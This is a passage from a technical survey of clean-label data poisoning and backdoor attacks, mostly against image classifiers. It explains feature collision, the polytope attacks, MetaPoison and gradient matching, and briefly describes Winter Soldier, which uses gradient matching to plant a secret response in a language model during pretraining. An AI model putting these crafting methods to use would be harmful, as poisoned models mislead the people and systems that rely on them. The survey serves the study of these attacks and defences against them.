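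The guarantee holds only if the victim's classifier fits the poisons. Zhu and colleagues assume a "rational victim" who overfits the training set, reasoning that accuracy on new images often keeps improving after the training loss has levelled off. In their experiments, they chose training settings to make the victim overfit.

The target also has to lie in the hull in the victim's own feature space, where the attacker can't check. Five points span at most four dimensions, and a typical feature vector has hundreds or thousands, so the target will almost never lie exactly in the hull. What the attacker can hope for is a small gap:

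$$s(x^t)\;\ge\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,s(p_j)\;-\;\|w\|\,\Big\|f(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j f(p_j)\Big\|$$

This extends the inequality for a single colliding poison. The victim misclassifies the target if the poisons' average score exceeds the penalty for the gap. Zhu and colleagues argue that surrounding the target leaves more room for error than colliding with it. For example, if the attack tolerates a gap of up to 0.2 in two dimensions, a single poison works on any target in a disc of area 0.13, while poisons at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) work on any target in a strip of area 0.93.

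### Centring the target

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) aims to correct a weakness in Convex Polytope. Once the target is just inside the hull, Convex Polytope's objective is zero, so the optimisation does not push the target further in.

Suppose three poisons have features at (0, 4), (−3, −2) and (3, −2) in a surrogate model's feature space. A target at (0, −1.9) is inside this triangle, but only 0.1 above its lower side. A target at (0, 0) is at the centre, about 1.8 from the nearest side. Both get a perfect score under the Convex Polytope objective. Now suppose the target is 0.5 lower relative to the poisons in the victim's feature space. The target near the edge moves to (0, −2.4), outside the triangle, while the central one moves to (0, −0.5) and stays inside.

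Bullseye Polytope makes the target central by fixing all the weights at $1/k$:

$$\min_{p}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(x^t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(x^t)\|^2}$$

The attacker now wants the plain average of the poisons' features to equal the target's. Equal weights should also make the attack less dependent on any one poison. For a target at (0, −1.9) in the triangle, each lower corner has about 49% of the weight and the top one has under 2%. If the victim misclassifies a poison at a lower corner, this affects nearly half of the weighted score, compared with a third under equal weights.

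Bullseye Polytope's objective looks similar to the ensemble version of feature collision, which Zhu and colleagues describe as Convex Polytope with all weights set to $1/k$. Aghakhani and colleagues correct this description, because ensemble collision sums the poisons' squared distances from the target, while Bullseye Polytope averages the poisons' features before measuring the distance. For poisons at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a target at (0, 0), the squared distances add up to 2, but the distance from the average to the target is 0, so only the collision objective pulls the poisons towards the target.

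Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether fixing the weights helps only because it simplifies the optimisation. Using five poisons, they compared equal weights with nine other fixed sets and ranked the sets by entropy, which measures evenness and peaks at about 2.32 when all five weights are equal. More even sets generally succeeded more often, especially against architectures missing from the surrogates. Convex Polytope's optimised weights settled at an entropy of about 1.70, which means that some poisons contributed little. The comparison supports centring as the reason for the improvement.

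### More surrogates at low cost

Using several surrogates helps the attacker find patterns that networks share, because the surrogates' individual differences tend to average out. Suppose the networks in the toy calculation have a common pattern of signs, and each one, including the victim, independently matches it on 80% of the pixels. One surrogate then agrees with the victim on 68% of pixels ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), and the victim's feature moves by about 0.28. If the attacker instead follows the majority among three surrogates, agreement rises to about 74% and the shift to about 0.37. With a very large number of surrogates, the attacker would recover the common pattern exactly, but the shift still couldn't exceed about 0.47 because the victim differs from that pattern on a fifth of the pixels.

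Each additional surrogate network takes up memory and time, so Zhu and colleagues also used dropout to vary the ones they had. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units and scales up the rest to compensate. It is normally used during training to reduce overfitting, but they kept it on while making the poisons, so each step used a slightly different version of every surrogate. In one of their examples, dropout substantially lowered the Convex Polytope loss on victim networks that were not used in the optimisation.

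Randomly switching off units makes Bullseye Polytope harder to optimise, because its target has to stay at the centre of a hull that keeps shifting. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore computed the features several times per step, with different units switched off each time, and averaged them.

The kind of surrogate may matter as well as the number used. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of adversarial examples, argues that models trained to resist perturbations make better surrogates than ordinary ones.

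Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, object that Convex Polytope still transfers poorly and relies heavily on an ensemble of several architectures. The independent benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues found a similar dependence for Bullseye Polytope, which did far worse with a single surrogate. Zheng and Li also write, mistakenly, that the victim's feature vector must have as many entries as the surrogates'. The attacker forms a separate hull in each surrogate's space, and the networks that Zhu and colleagues combined already had feature vectors of different lengths.

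### Tests against unseen networks

Both attacks were designed mainly for linear transfer learning, though versions for end-to-end fine-tuning apply the same objectives at several layers. Aghakhani and colleagues tested both attacks under Zhu and colleagues' conditions, using images from CIFAR-10. The surrogates and the victims' feature extractors were trained on the same 48,000 images. The victim then trained its last layer on 500 other images, 50 from each class. Five of the 500 were poisoned images of ships, meant to make the victim label one particular frog as a ship. The researchers repeated the attack for 50 frogs.

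The attacker had 18 surrogates, covering six architectures at three dropout levels each. Six of the eight victims were grey-box, meaning they shared an architecture with some of the surrogates. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, had architectures the attacker had not used.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, ensemble feature collision succeeded on at most half of the frog images against any victim, while Convex Polytope succeeded on nearly half or more against most victims. Aghakhani and colleagues found that Bullseye Polytope, with features averaged over three dropout draws, had an average success rate 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's.

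The saving in time was much larger. On the same hardware, making five poisons for one target took 1,002 minutes with Convex Polytope and 47 with Bullseye Polytope, or 88 if Bullseye Polytope used the three dropout draws. Convex Polytope alternates between finding the best weights for each surrogate and adjusting the pixels. Bullseye Polytope skips the first step, which took about 15 of Convex Polytope's 17 hours. With ten poisons and a shorter optimisation, Convex Polytope took 603 minutes and Bullseye Polytope took seven.

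The table gives results for Bullseye Polytope with that shorter optimisation, averaged over the eight victims.

| Poisons among the 500 images | Attack success rate | Poisons the victim classified as labelled | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.00% | 82.33% | 91.92% |
| 5 | 42.50% | 84.45% | 91.76% |
| 7 | 49.50% | 86.57% | 91.67% |
| 10 | 57.75% | 88.98% | 91.60% |

The third column shows that the "rational victim" is an idealisation. With five poisons, the victims failed to fit about 16% of them, so the proposition's condition often did not hold. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the failures were usually caused by a few clean frog images in the fine-tuning set whose features lay close to the target's. These images kept the target on the frog side of the boundary, and often put some of the poisons there too.

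More poisons help because they raise the chance of outnumbering the real frogs near the target. Aghakhani and colleagues checked whether using more poisons also let them surround the target more accurately, and generally it did not. Which class holds the majority near the target also matters for defences that filter training images by comparing them with their neighbours.

These success rates depend on a perturbation budget of about 25/255, roughly three times the 8/255 that Schwarzschild and colleagues allow. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that their poisons contain noticeable noise. When they cut the budget to about 8/255, success with five poisons fell from 42.5% to 33%, and at a tenth of the original budget it was 4.5%. Raising the budget above the original brought almost no benefit, because stronger perturbations don't affect the clean frog images near the target.

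The choice of frogs and ships made the attack look slightly better than it is. Over all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets for each pair, Bullseye Polytope with three dropout draws succeeded 40.83% of the time, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships. It succeeded much less often when the attacker wanted the label "airplane" or "deer".

### With different pretraining images, success falls to 20–25%

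In the tests described so far, the attacker did not know the victim's weights but knew every image used to train the victim's extractor. Both research teams also tried surrogates trained on other images, which affected the outcome more than which of the two attacks they used.

Aghakhani and colleagues pretrained the victims on 2,400 images from each class and the surrogates on another set of 2,400 per class. When the two sets had no images in common, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope each succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and Bullseye Polytope's centring of the target hardly helped. When the sets shared half of their images, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was higher than Convex Polytope's by 5.82 points without repeated dropout draws and by 8.56 points with three draws.

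The success rate is about half of what Bullseye Polytope achieved with five poisons and full knowledge of the pretraining images. Some of the drop may be because every network in the new test learned from half as many images as before. But that can't explain why Bullseye Polytope lost its advantage between 50% and zero overlap, since the networks in both conditions learned from the same number of images.

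One likely reason is that surrogates trained on the same images share quirks that come from those images. Adding more surrogates, or varying them with dropout, doesn't average those quirks out. They help the attacker if the victim learned from the same images, because it then has them too. Otherwise, the optimisation has centred the target in a hull whose shape partly reflects data the victim never trained on.

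Zhu and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar test with 12 surrogates. Their poisons still worked against some victims with no overlap, including networks with architectures unlike the surrogates'. The attack transferred better to large networks such as DenseNet121 than to small ones such as MobileNetV2, and they concluded that it may remain powerful as long as the victim's extractor generalises well. The two accounts are compatible, because a success rate of 20–25% from five images is a threat to a victim who can't tolerate a single error, but an attacker who needs one particular misclassification will probably fail.

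Even the test with no overlap gave the attacker an advantage, because both sets of images came from CIFAR-10 and shared the same ten classes, small image size and collection method. An attacker who had to guess what kind of images a private extractor was trained on would know less. This problem doesn't arise when the victim uses a standard public model, since the attacker can download it too.

### Using one public model

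Guo and Liu claim in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that their attack, BlackCard, needs neither an ensemble nor any knowledge of the victim's training images. It uses a single public pretrained model for the same kind of task. The attacker must also know which classes the victim's model distinguishes.

The attacker first makes a copy of the public model and trains it to give the target the wrong label. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that this corrupted copy assigns to the base image's class, and let $f$ be the feature extractor of the original public model. The poison is the image that minimises

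$$\|x-x^b\|^2+\alpha\Big(\big(g(x)-1\big)^2-\|f(x)-f(x^b)\|^2+\|f(x)-f(x^t)\|^2\Big)$$

The first and last terms are the same as in feature collision. The second pushes the corrupted copy toward high confidence in the wrong label, and the third, which is subtracted, pushes the poison's features away from those of its base image. Guo and Liu want the label to depend on the target's features and not on anything left over from the base image.

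Some researchers assume that the victim's feature extractor is at least as good as the attacker's public model, so it will also detect the target's features in the poison. They therefore advise attackers to pick a public model that is no better than the victim's, and report success close to 100% even when the public model is clearly weaker.

That is far above anything Convex Polytope or Bullseye Polytope achieved against unknown extractors, but the figures are hard to compare because the BlackCard objective penalises large changes to the base image without limiting the change to any pixel. Its poisons may therefore differ from their base images more than a fixed budget would allow. The assumption about quality is also weaker than it sounds, because a network can be more accurate than the public model and still respond to different invisible patterns, as supervised and self-supervised networks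 do in Li and colleagues' experiments. In the toy calculation, the poison's movement depends on how many signs the two networks share, and a better victim doesn't necessarily share more of them.

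## What happens when the victim's training changes the features?

When the victim fine-tunes every layer, training can change the features that the attacker worked to match. Shafahi and colleagues tested feature collision in this setting. They took a small version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, that was already trained on CIFAR-10. They then continued training all its layers on CIFAR-10 plus one poison, a picture of a frog whose features matched those of the target, a picture of an airplane.

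The attack failed. Before retraining, the poison and the target had nearly the same features, as intended. After retraining, the poison's features were again close to those of the frogs, while the target's were still close to those of the airplanes. The last layer's decision boundary had barely moved, unlike in the dog-and-fish test.

A target is guaranteed to follow a colliding poison only if their features stay close. Here the network fitted the poison by moving the poison's features away from the target's, and left the boundary where it was. Shafahi and colleagues explain that a collision exploits flaws in the early layers, which respond to a faint pattern of pixels as if it were part of an airplane. Training on the poison with the label "frog" corrects those flaws. Defenders correct such flaws deliberately in adversarial training, where they train a network on perturbed images with correct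 labels so that it stops responding to the perturbations.

### Overlaying a faint copy of the target

To stop training from separating the poison and the target, Shafahi and colleagues blended some of the target into each base image before perturbing it:

$$x^b\;\leftarrow\;\gamma\,x^t+(1-\gamma)\,x^b$$

Watermarking overlays the target on the base image at opacity $\gamma$, usually 30%. The poison then contains part of the target, so correcting the early layers no longer removes all the overlap. The attack also uses about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. To resist them, the network would have to find features that separate all 50 from the target while keeping the target in its own class.

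The network often didn't learn such features. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made it label a bird as a dog. The last layer's boundary again moved by only a fraction of a degree, but this time the target crossed it. Training moved the features of both the target and the poisons towards the poisons' class.

When the attacker wanted an airplane labelled as a frog, the attack succeeded 53% of the time for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the time for the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence. In a test on one airplane, the attack failed when Shafahi and colleagues omitted the overlay, omitted the feature collision, or made all the poisons from a single frog picture.

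The overlay makes the poisons much easier to see. At 30% opacity, it can change a pixel by up to 76 of its 255 steps, compared with 2 in the strictest version of the dog-and-fish attack. Shafahi and colleagues say the overlay is often hard to recognise at 30% in the tiny CIFAR-10 images and noticeable at 50%. The frog poisons looked less clean than the dog ones. The researchers argue that a labeller who doesn't know the target, and doesn't see the poisons side by side, probably wouldn't suspect anything. Geiping and colleagues, however, treat watermarking as separate from clean-label poisoning and describe it as easy to detect.

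### Matching the target at several depths

The polytope attacks, which surround the target with poisons in feature space, also fail against end-to-end fine-tuning if the attacker uses only the last layer's features. Zhu and colleagues recorded almost no successes, and none against ResNet50, although the surrogates included that architecture. The most vulnerable victim was ResNet18, a smaller network that the attacker hadn't used as a surrogate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that networks which generalise well can learn to tell the poisons from the target, so good generalisation helps the victim here, although it helped the attacker in linear transfer learning.

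Zhu and colleagues addressed this by applying the polytope objective at several depths of each surrogate. If each surrogate has $n$ blocks of layers and $J_l$ is the objective computed from the surrogates' outputs after block $l$, the attacker minimises the sum $J_1+\dots+J_n$. They give two reasons why this should help. Features from shallower layers separate the classes less well, so the target is more likely to fall outside its own class. Each shortened network also acts as an extra surrogate, which adds variety. Bullseye Polytope uses the same extension.

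With this change, Convex Polytope succeeded more than 60% of the time against every grey-box victim. Aghakhani and colleagues then compared the two attacks on eight victim architectures, four of which the attacker had as surrogates. Bullseye Polytope's average success rate was 18.25 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, or 26.75 points higher when Bullseye Polytope averaged features over three dropout draws. The advantage was much larger than with frozen extractors. Crafting the poisons took 15 minutes for Bullseye Polytope, 98 minutes with the three draws, and 1,180 minutes for Convex Polytope.

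Neither Convex Polytope nor Bullseye Polytope worked well against GoogLeNet. Both research teams attribute this to GoogLeNet's architecture, which differs the most from the surrogates'. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failure, because Bullseye Polytope improved on Convex Polytope by about 18 points against three other victims whose architectures the attacker also lacked. In the earlier tests with frozen extractors, the surrogates had included GoogLeNet.

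Aghakhani and colleagues also tested a victim who pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on photographs of cars. The attacker crafted poisons from one photograph of a car, and the researchers tested the victim on photographs of the same car from other angles. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 51% of these and Convex Polytope on 34%. When the attacker used five photographs and aimed for their average features, Bullseye Polytope's success rate rose by 12 percentage points with the same number of poisons.

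In these experiments, the victim fine-tuned gently on a small dataset, so the features stayed close to the pretrained ones, which the surrogates could approximate. A victim who trains from scratch does not start from features that surrogates can approximate in this way.

### Looking a few training steps ahead

When Huang and colleagues tested feature-collision poisons on networks trained from random weights, none of the attacks succeeded, whatever share of the data they poisoned. Their own attack, MetaPoison, goes back to the bilevel problem and asks how changing a poison would affect the weights that training produces. A full training run is too long to differentiate through, so they look only two steps ahead. Starting from a surrogate's current weights $\theta_0$, they compute

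$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1)$$

where $L$ is the training loss on the data, including the current poisons, and $\alpha$ is the size of a training step. They then measure the loss $\ell(x^t,y^{\text{adv}};\theta_2)$, which is low when the network gives the target the wrong label, and work backwards through both steps to find how each poison pixel affects it.

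Huang and colleagues justify looking only two steps ahead by citing a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from a short look-ahead shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A long look-ahead would also fit the poisons too closely to one training run, which the victim won't repeat.

Poisons made with a single surrogate worked on that network at that stage of its training but failed on new ones. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from 0 to 23 epochs (passes through the training data). After each update to the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more epoch on clean data. A surrogate that reaches the end of its schedule starts again from new random weights. The poisons thus have to steer training toward the attacker's goal from many different points.

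Huang and colleagues first repeated the fine-tuning experiment of Shafahi and colleagues. MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images and without an overlay. Its poisons didn't collide with the target or lie among images of the target's class, yet the target had moved to the wrong side of the boundary after fine-tuning.

Against victims trained from scratch, MetaPoison succeeded 40–90% of the time when 1% of the training set was poisoned, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. It succeeded 72% of the time when the victim was a ResNet20 and the attacker wanted birds labelled as dogs. Occasionally, a single poisoned dog image was enough. Poisons made on ResNet20 also succeeded more than 70% of the time on the two other architectures tested, but poisons made on one of them, VGG13, did much worse on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues then uploaded poisoned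 data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model and hides its architecture and settings from the customer. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded.

The objective also lets the attacker pursue goals that feature collision can't achieve. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the dataset using only images from the target's own class, to push the target out of that class. The victim model misclassified every targeted bird and 95% of the targeted airplanes. They compare this to people submitting altered photographs of themselves so that a face-recognition system won't identify them later.

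MetaPoison's main drawback is its cost. Geiping and colleagues, who include Huang, count three epochs' worth of work per surrogate for each look-ahead and double this for the backward pass. With 60 updates to the poisons and 24 surrogates, the total is

$$3\times 2\times 60\times 24=8{,}640\ \text{epochs}$$

They add 253 epochs for preparing the staggered surrogates, for a total of 8,893. The numbers from 0 to 23 add up to 276, not 253, so the total should be 8,916. That would be enough to train more than 200 of the CIFAR-10 victims in their own experiments.

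Huang and colleagues present MetaPoison's computation more favourably, counting 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, compared with 12,000 for feature collision. They report that making 500 CIFAR-10 poisons takes about six hours on one graphics processor. But each of MetaPoison's look-aheads has to process the clean data as well as the poisons, so the computation grows with the dataset. For ImageNet, which has over a million images, Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one processor.

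### Imitating the gradient of a mislabelled target

Training on a copy of the fish photograph labelled "dog" would change the weights in a direction that teaches the mistake. Geiping and colleagues perturb real dog pictures so that training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction. Ideally, the poisons would satisfy

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x^t,y^{\text{adv}};\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i;\theta)$$

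for every set of weights $\theta$ that the victim's network passes through. The lengths of these gradients vary too much during training for this to be achievable, so the attacker matches only their direction, and only at one set of weights. Write $g_t$ for the target's gradient on the left and $g_p$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients. The attacker trains one surrogate on clean data, or downloads one, fixes its weights, and minimises

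$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. This method is called gradient matching.

Take a network with only two weights. Suppose the gradient that would teach it to call the fish a dog is $g_t=(4,3)$, and an unaltered dog picture has the gradient $(1,-2)$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so with a step size of 0.01, training on the dog picture changes them by $(-0.01,\,0.02)$. The loss for calling the fish a dog changes by about

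$$4\times(-0.01)+3\times 0.02=+0.02$$

and the network becomes slightly less likely to make the mistake. Now suppose the attacker perturbs the picture until its gradient is $(1,1)$. The same step changes the weights by $(-0.01,-0.01)$ and lowers the loss by about 0.07. The poison's gradient is much shorter than the target's, but the cosine is 0.99, so $\mathcal{B}$ is only 0.01.

Unlike feature collision, gradient matching uses the gradients for the weights of every layer, so it accounts for how the extractor will change. It also needs far less computation than MetaPoison, because each update involves only the poisons and one fixed surrogate. The attacker doesn't need to process the clean data.

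### Does the alignment last through training?

Geiping and colleagues support the method with a standard argument about gradient descent. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ be the loss for giving the target the wrong label, and let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss. After a step of size $\alpha$, the new weights are $\theta'=\theta-\alpha g$, and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta')\;\leq\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\|g_t\|\,\|g\|\cos\varphi+\alpha^2 C\,\|g\|^2$$

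Here $\varphi$ is the angle between $g_t$ and $g$, and $C$ limits how quickly the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ can change. If $\varphi$ is less than 90 degrees, the middle term is a reduction that outweighs the last term when the step is small enough. The victim then lowers the attacker's loss while trying only to lower the training loss. If $\cos\varphi$ stays above some fixed positive number from some point on, and the steps stay small enough, the gradient of the attacker's loss eventually shrinks to zero.

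The argument depends on the gradients staying aligned for almost all of training, but the attacker aligns them only at the final weights of a trained surrogate. The victim starts from different weights and passes through different ones during training. The argument also concerns the gradient of the whole training set, while the attacker controls only the poisons' contribution to it. With 1% of the data poisoned and 128 images per batch, a batch holds about one poison on average. A gradient of zero also means only that training has stopped lowering the attacker's loss, which could happen before the victim misclassifies the target.

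Geiping and colleagues measured gradient alignment while a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. They compared the target's gradient with the gradient of each full batch, clean images included, and averaged the cosine over each epoch. The average stayed positive throughout training. In a network trained on clean data, it started positive and then turned negative, as expected if ordinary training teaches the network to label the target correctly. So the alignment carried over to weights that the attacker never saw, although the theory doesn't explain why it should.

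The victim's random changes to the images can make the attack fail. When neither side cropped or flipped images, every attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded. When only the victim did, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It recovered to 91.25% when the attacker also applied random crops, shifts and flips while crafting the poisons. Geiping and colleagues improved the attack further with little extra effort by starting the optimisation several times from random perturbations and keeping the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

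### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares gradient matching with earlier methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. All victim models were trained from scratch, and each result covers ten targets with eight victims per target. For the two feature-space methods, Geiping and colleagues kept their own crafting procedure and changed only the objective.

| Method | Six-layer network, budget 32/255 | ResNet-18, budget 16/255 |
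|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope objective | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision objective | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

Feature matching can still work when the victim trains from scratch if the network is shallow and the budget is large, but it almost never works on the deeper network. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MetaPoison, which was tuned for a budget of 8/255 plus a slight change of colour. Its figure in the six-layer column is for a budget of 16/255 because it did worse with 32/255.

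Gradient matching was also the first attack of this kind to work on the full ImageNet dataset. The attacker downloaded a public pretrained model and crafted the poisons in under four hours of processor time, without training an ImageNet classifier. Against a newly trained ResNet-18, 80% of attacks succeeded with 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel changes limited to 8/255. This figure is less precise than the CIFAR-10 ones because it comes from about ten targets, with only one victim model trained for each.

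The public model was trained on clean versions of the victim's images, so the attacker knew the victim's data almost perfectly. To weaken this assumption, Geiping and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random half of ImageNet and the victim on a different random half, which also removed about half of the poisons from the victim's training set. Four of five attacks still succeeded, and three of five did when each side used only 30% of the data.

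Changing the victim's architecture weakened the attack more. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of attacks on other ResNet-18s, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. Using six surrogates, two of each architecture, raised the VGG11 figure to 35%, but those surrogates included the victim's own architecture. Geiping and colleagues tested Cloud AutoML with one ImageNet target and a budget of 32/255, four times as large. The wrong label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five in all of them.

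One set of poisons can't easily work on several targets, because the gradients of unrelated targets point in different directions. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate per target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36% with four. This is a serious problem for a backdoor attacker, whose trigger has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

### Retraining the surrogate while crafting

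*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted gradient matching to backdoors. The attacker adds a small coloured patch to images of one class, such as dogs, to make the victim label them as another, such as cats. The patch never appears in the training data. The attacker computes the gradient that would train a model to label patched dogs as cats, averaged over many dog pictures, then perturbs cat pictures so that their training gradient points the same way. These dogs all share a class and a patch, so their gradients should be more similar than those of unrelated targets.

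When this attack used a fixed surrogate trained on clean data, the poisons could fit that network too closely and lose their effect as the victim trained on them and its weights changed. Souri and colleagues therefore retrained the surrogate on the current poisoned data at regular intervals, then continued adjusting the poisons using the new weights.

On CIFAR-10, the attack was tested on a ResNet-18 with 1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 16/255. Its success rate was 63% without retraining, 71% with two rounds of retraining and 85% with four. Eight rounds added only about one point. On ImageNet, two rounds doubled the success rate from 22% to 44%. Retraining helped more than adding surrogates. Four surrogates without retraining reached 75% on CIFAR-10, ten points less than one surrogate with four rounds.

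Souri and colleagues also chose which images to poison, picking those whose loss had the largest gradients on the surrogate because these should influence training most. With neither retraining nor selection, the success rate was 34%. Retraining alone raised it to 59%, and selection alone to 63%. During a victim's training, poisons made with both techniques stayed much better aligned with the attacker's gradient than those made with neither. This supports the explanation that retraining helps the attacker predict the weights the victim will have.

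Retraining the surrogate model while making the poisons doesn't remove the attack's dependence on architecture. Poisons made with retraining on one ResNet-18 succeeded only 29% of the time on MobileNet-V2 and 32% on VGG11. Poisons made without retraining on four surrogates, none with the victim's architecture, succeeded between 42% and 63% of the time across three victims. Smaller perturbations also weakened the attack. With a budget of 8/255, success fell to 37% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet. Results varied widely between pairs of classes.

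### Work since 2025

Gradient matching remains a standard test. *SAGE*, from October 2026, uses it as one of three representative clean-label attacks, alongside feature collision and Bullseye Polytope. Xu and colleagues re-examined its success rate on 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the other nine classes, which made 900 attacks, and trained eight victims from scratch for each attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded on every victim, while 17% succeeded on fewer than 40% of their victims.

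Xu and colleagues could partly predict this from clean networks alone. Images that a network labels inconsistently during training are easier to poison. So are images for which a small step along the target's own gradient is enough to flip the label. They measure this as

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ \text{the network with weights } \theta-\eta\,g_t \text{ assigns } x^t \text{ the label } y^{\text{adv}}\}$$

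Gradient matching designs poisons to push the weights in approximately this direction, so $\delta$ measures how far they would have to push if the match were perfect. An attacker who can choose among several targets could use $\delta$ to pick an easy one.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) extends gradient matching to text. It makes a language model learn a secret response during pretraining, although the response never appears in the training data. The attacker uses an existing pretrained language model to search for text whose gradient matches that of the secret prompt and response. Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the search first adjusts probabilities over possible words.

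Another line of work uses influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to a frozen extractor, to choose and alter training examples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), one such attack, Infusion, changes behaviour reliably only in image models. In transformers and language models, its effects fade as training goes on. Shafahi and colleagues had the same problem when the victim's training moved their poison images back toward the frog images in feature space.

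MetaPoison looked only two steps ahead to avoid differentiating through a whole training run, which has since become practical at larger scale. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced an efficient way to compute the gradients and a way to make training smooth enough for them to be useful. Its poisons were ten times as effective as earlier ones at lowering a model's overall accuracy. A triggerless attacker could use the same gradients to aim at a single target, but would still have to guess the victim's architecture, initial weights and order of batches.

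## How do backdoor attackers use a pretrained model to choose triggers and images?

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the trigger has to compete with the natural features that already explain a picture's label. To see how much this weakens the attack, suppose a network decides between "dog" and "not dog" by adding the evidence $a$ from a picture's natural features to a weight $v$ for the trigger, which starts at zero. The probability it gives to "dog" is

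$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+v)}}$$

Under the usual training loss, each triggered dog picture pushes $v$ up in proportion to $1-p$. A clear picture with $a=4$ has $p=0.982$, so its push is 0.018, while a confusing picture with $a=-2$ has $p=0.119$ and a push of 0.881, about 49 times as strong.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed the problem on CIFAR-10 by stamping a small black-and-white patch on pictures from the target class and changing nothing else. Even when 1,250 of the class's 5,000 pictures carried the patch, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

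*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists three ways around this: suppressing the natural features, feature collision, and strong, purpose-made triggers. Later work added a fourth, looking for images that are already hard to classify. A pretrained or surrogate model can help with all four.

### Weakening the natural features

Turner and colleagues made each picture harder to classify before adding the patch. They took a separate pretrained classifier with weights $\theta$ and looked for the small change to a picture $x$ that most increases the loss for its correct label $y$:

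$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(x',y;\theta)$$

This is an ordinary adversarial example, but the attacker uses it to mislead a network during training instead of afterwards. The altered bird still looks like a bird and keeps the label "bird", but it contains invisible patterns associated with another class, so the patch becomes the easiest clue to the label. The method relies on transfer because the picture has to be hard to classify for the victim's network as well as the attacker's.

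Turner and colleagues limited the total size of each image's change to 300 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 5 steps per colour value if spread evenly. With 75 images altered this way, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time on half of the classes. Accuracy on clean images did not visibly change.

Turner and colleagues also tried using a generative network to blend pictures with another class. This also makes the pictures hard to classify, but the backdoor was weaker. They suggest that the blended pictures are blurry and contain few features, so a weak link between trigger and label is enough to fit them. In the toy example, a blurry picture has $a=0$, and $v=3$ already gives a probability of 0.95. With that $v$, the model would still classify a sharp cat picture with $a=-4$ as "not dog" when the attacker adds the trigger. An adversarially perturbed picture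 with $a=-2$ needs $v=5$ to reach the same probability, which is enough to outweigh the cat's features. Adding a little random noise to the poisons strengthened the backdoor and adding a lot weakened it, which supports this explanation.

Turner and colleagues checked whether the victim relied on the patch by removing it from the poisons and measuring the loss during training. The loss stayed high without the patch, but with it was about as low as on clean pictures, and often lower. When every picture in the target class was a poison, the network misclassified the whole class whenever the patch was missing.

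The attacker can also use a faint patch in the training data and a fully visible one when attacking the trained model. When the faint patch worked more than 20% of the time, the visible one raised the success rate to nearly 100%. Random crops and flips during training made a patch in one corner useless, but copies in all four corners worked better with this augmentation than without it.

In these experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had data from the same source, covering all classes. Turner and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, whose model had a very different architecture and was trained on CINIC-10, another dataset with the same ten classes. This attack was less effective but still did much better than the patch alone.

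### Hiding the trigger with feature collision

A visible patch could give the poisons away. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data altogether. Their attacker pastes the trigger on a picture from another class, called the source class, to get a triggered picture $\tilde s$. They then perturb a picture $x^b$ from the target class to solve

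$$\min_{z}\;\|f(z)-f(\tilde s)\|_2^2\quad\text{with } \|z-x^b\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

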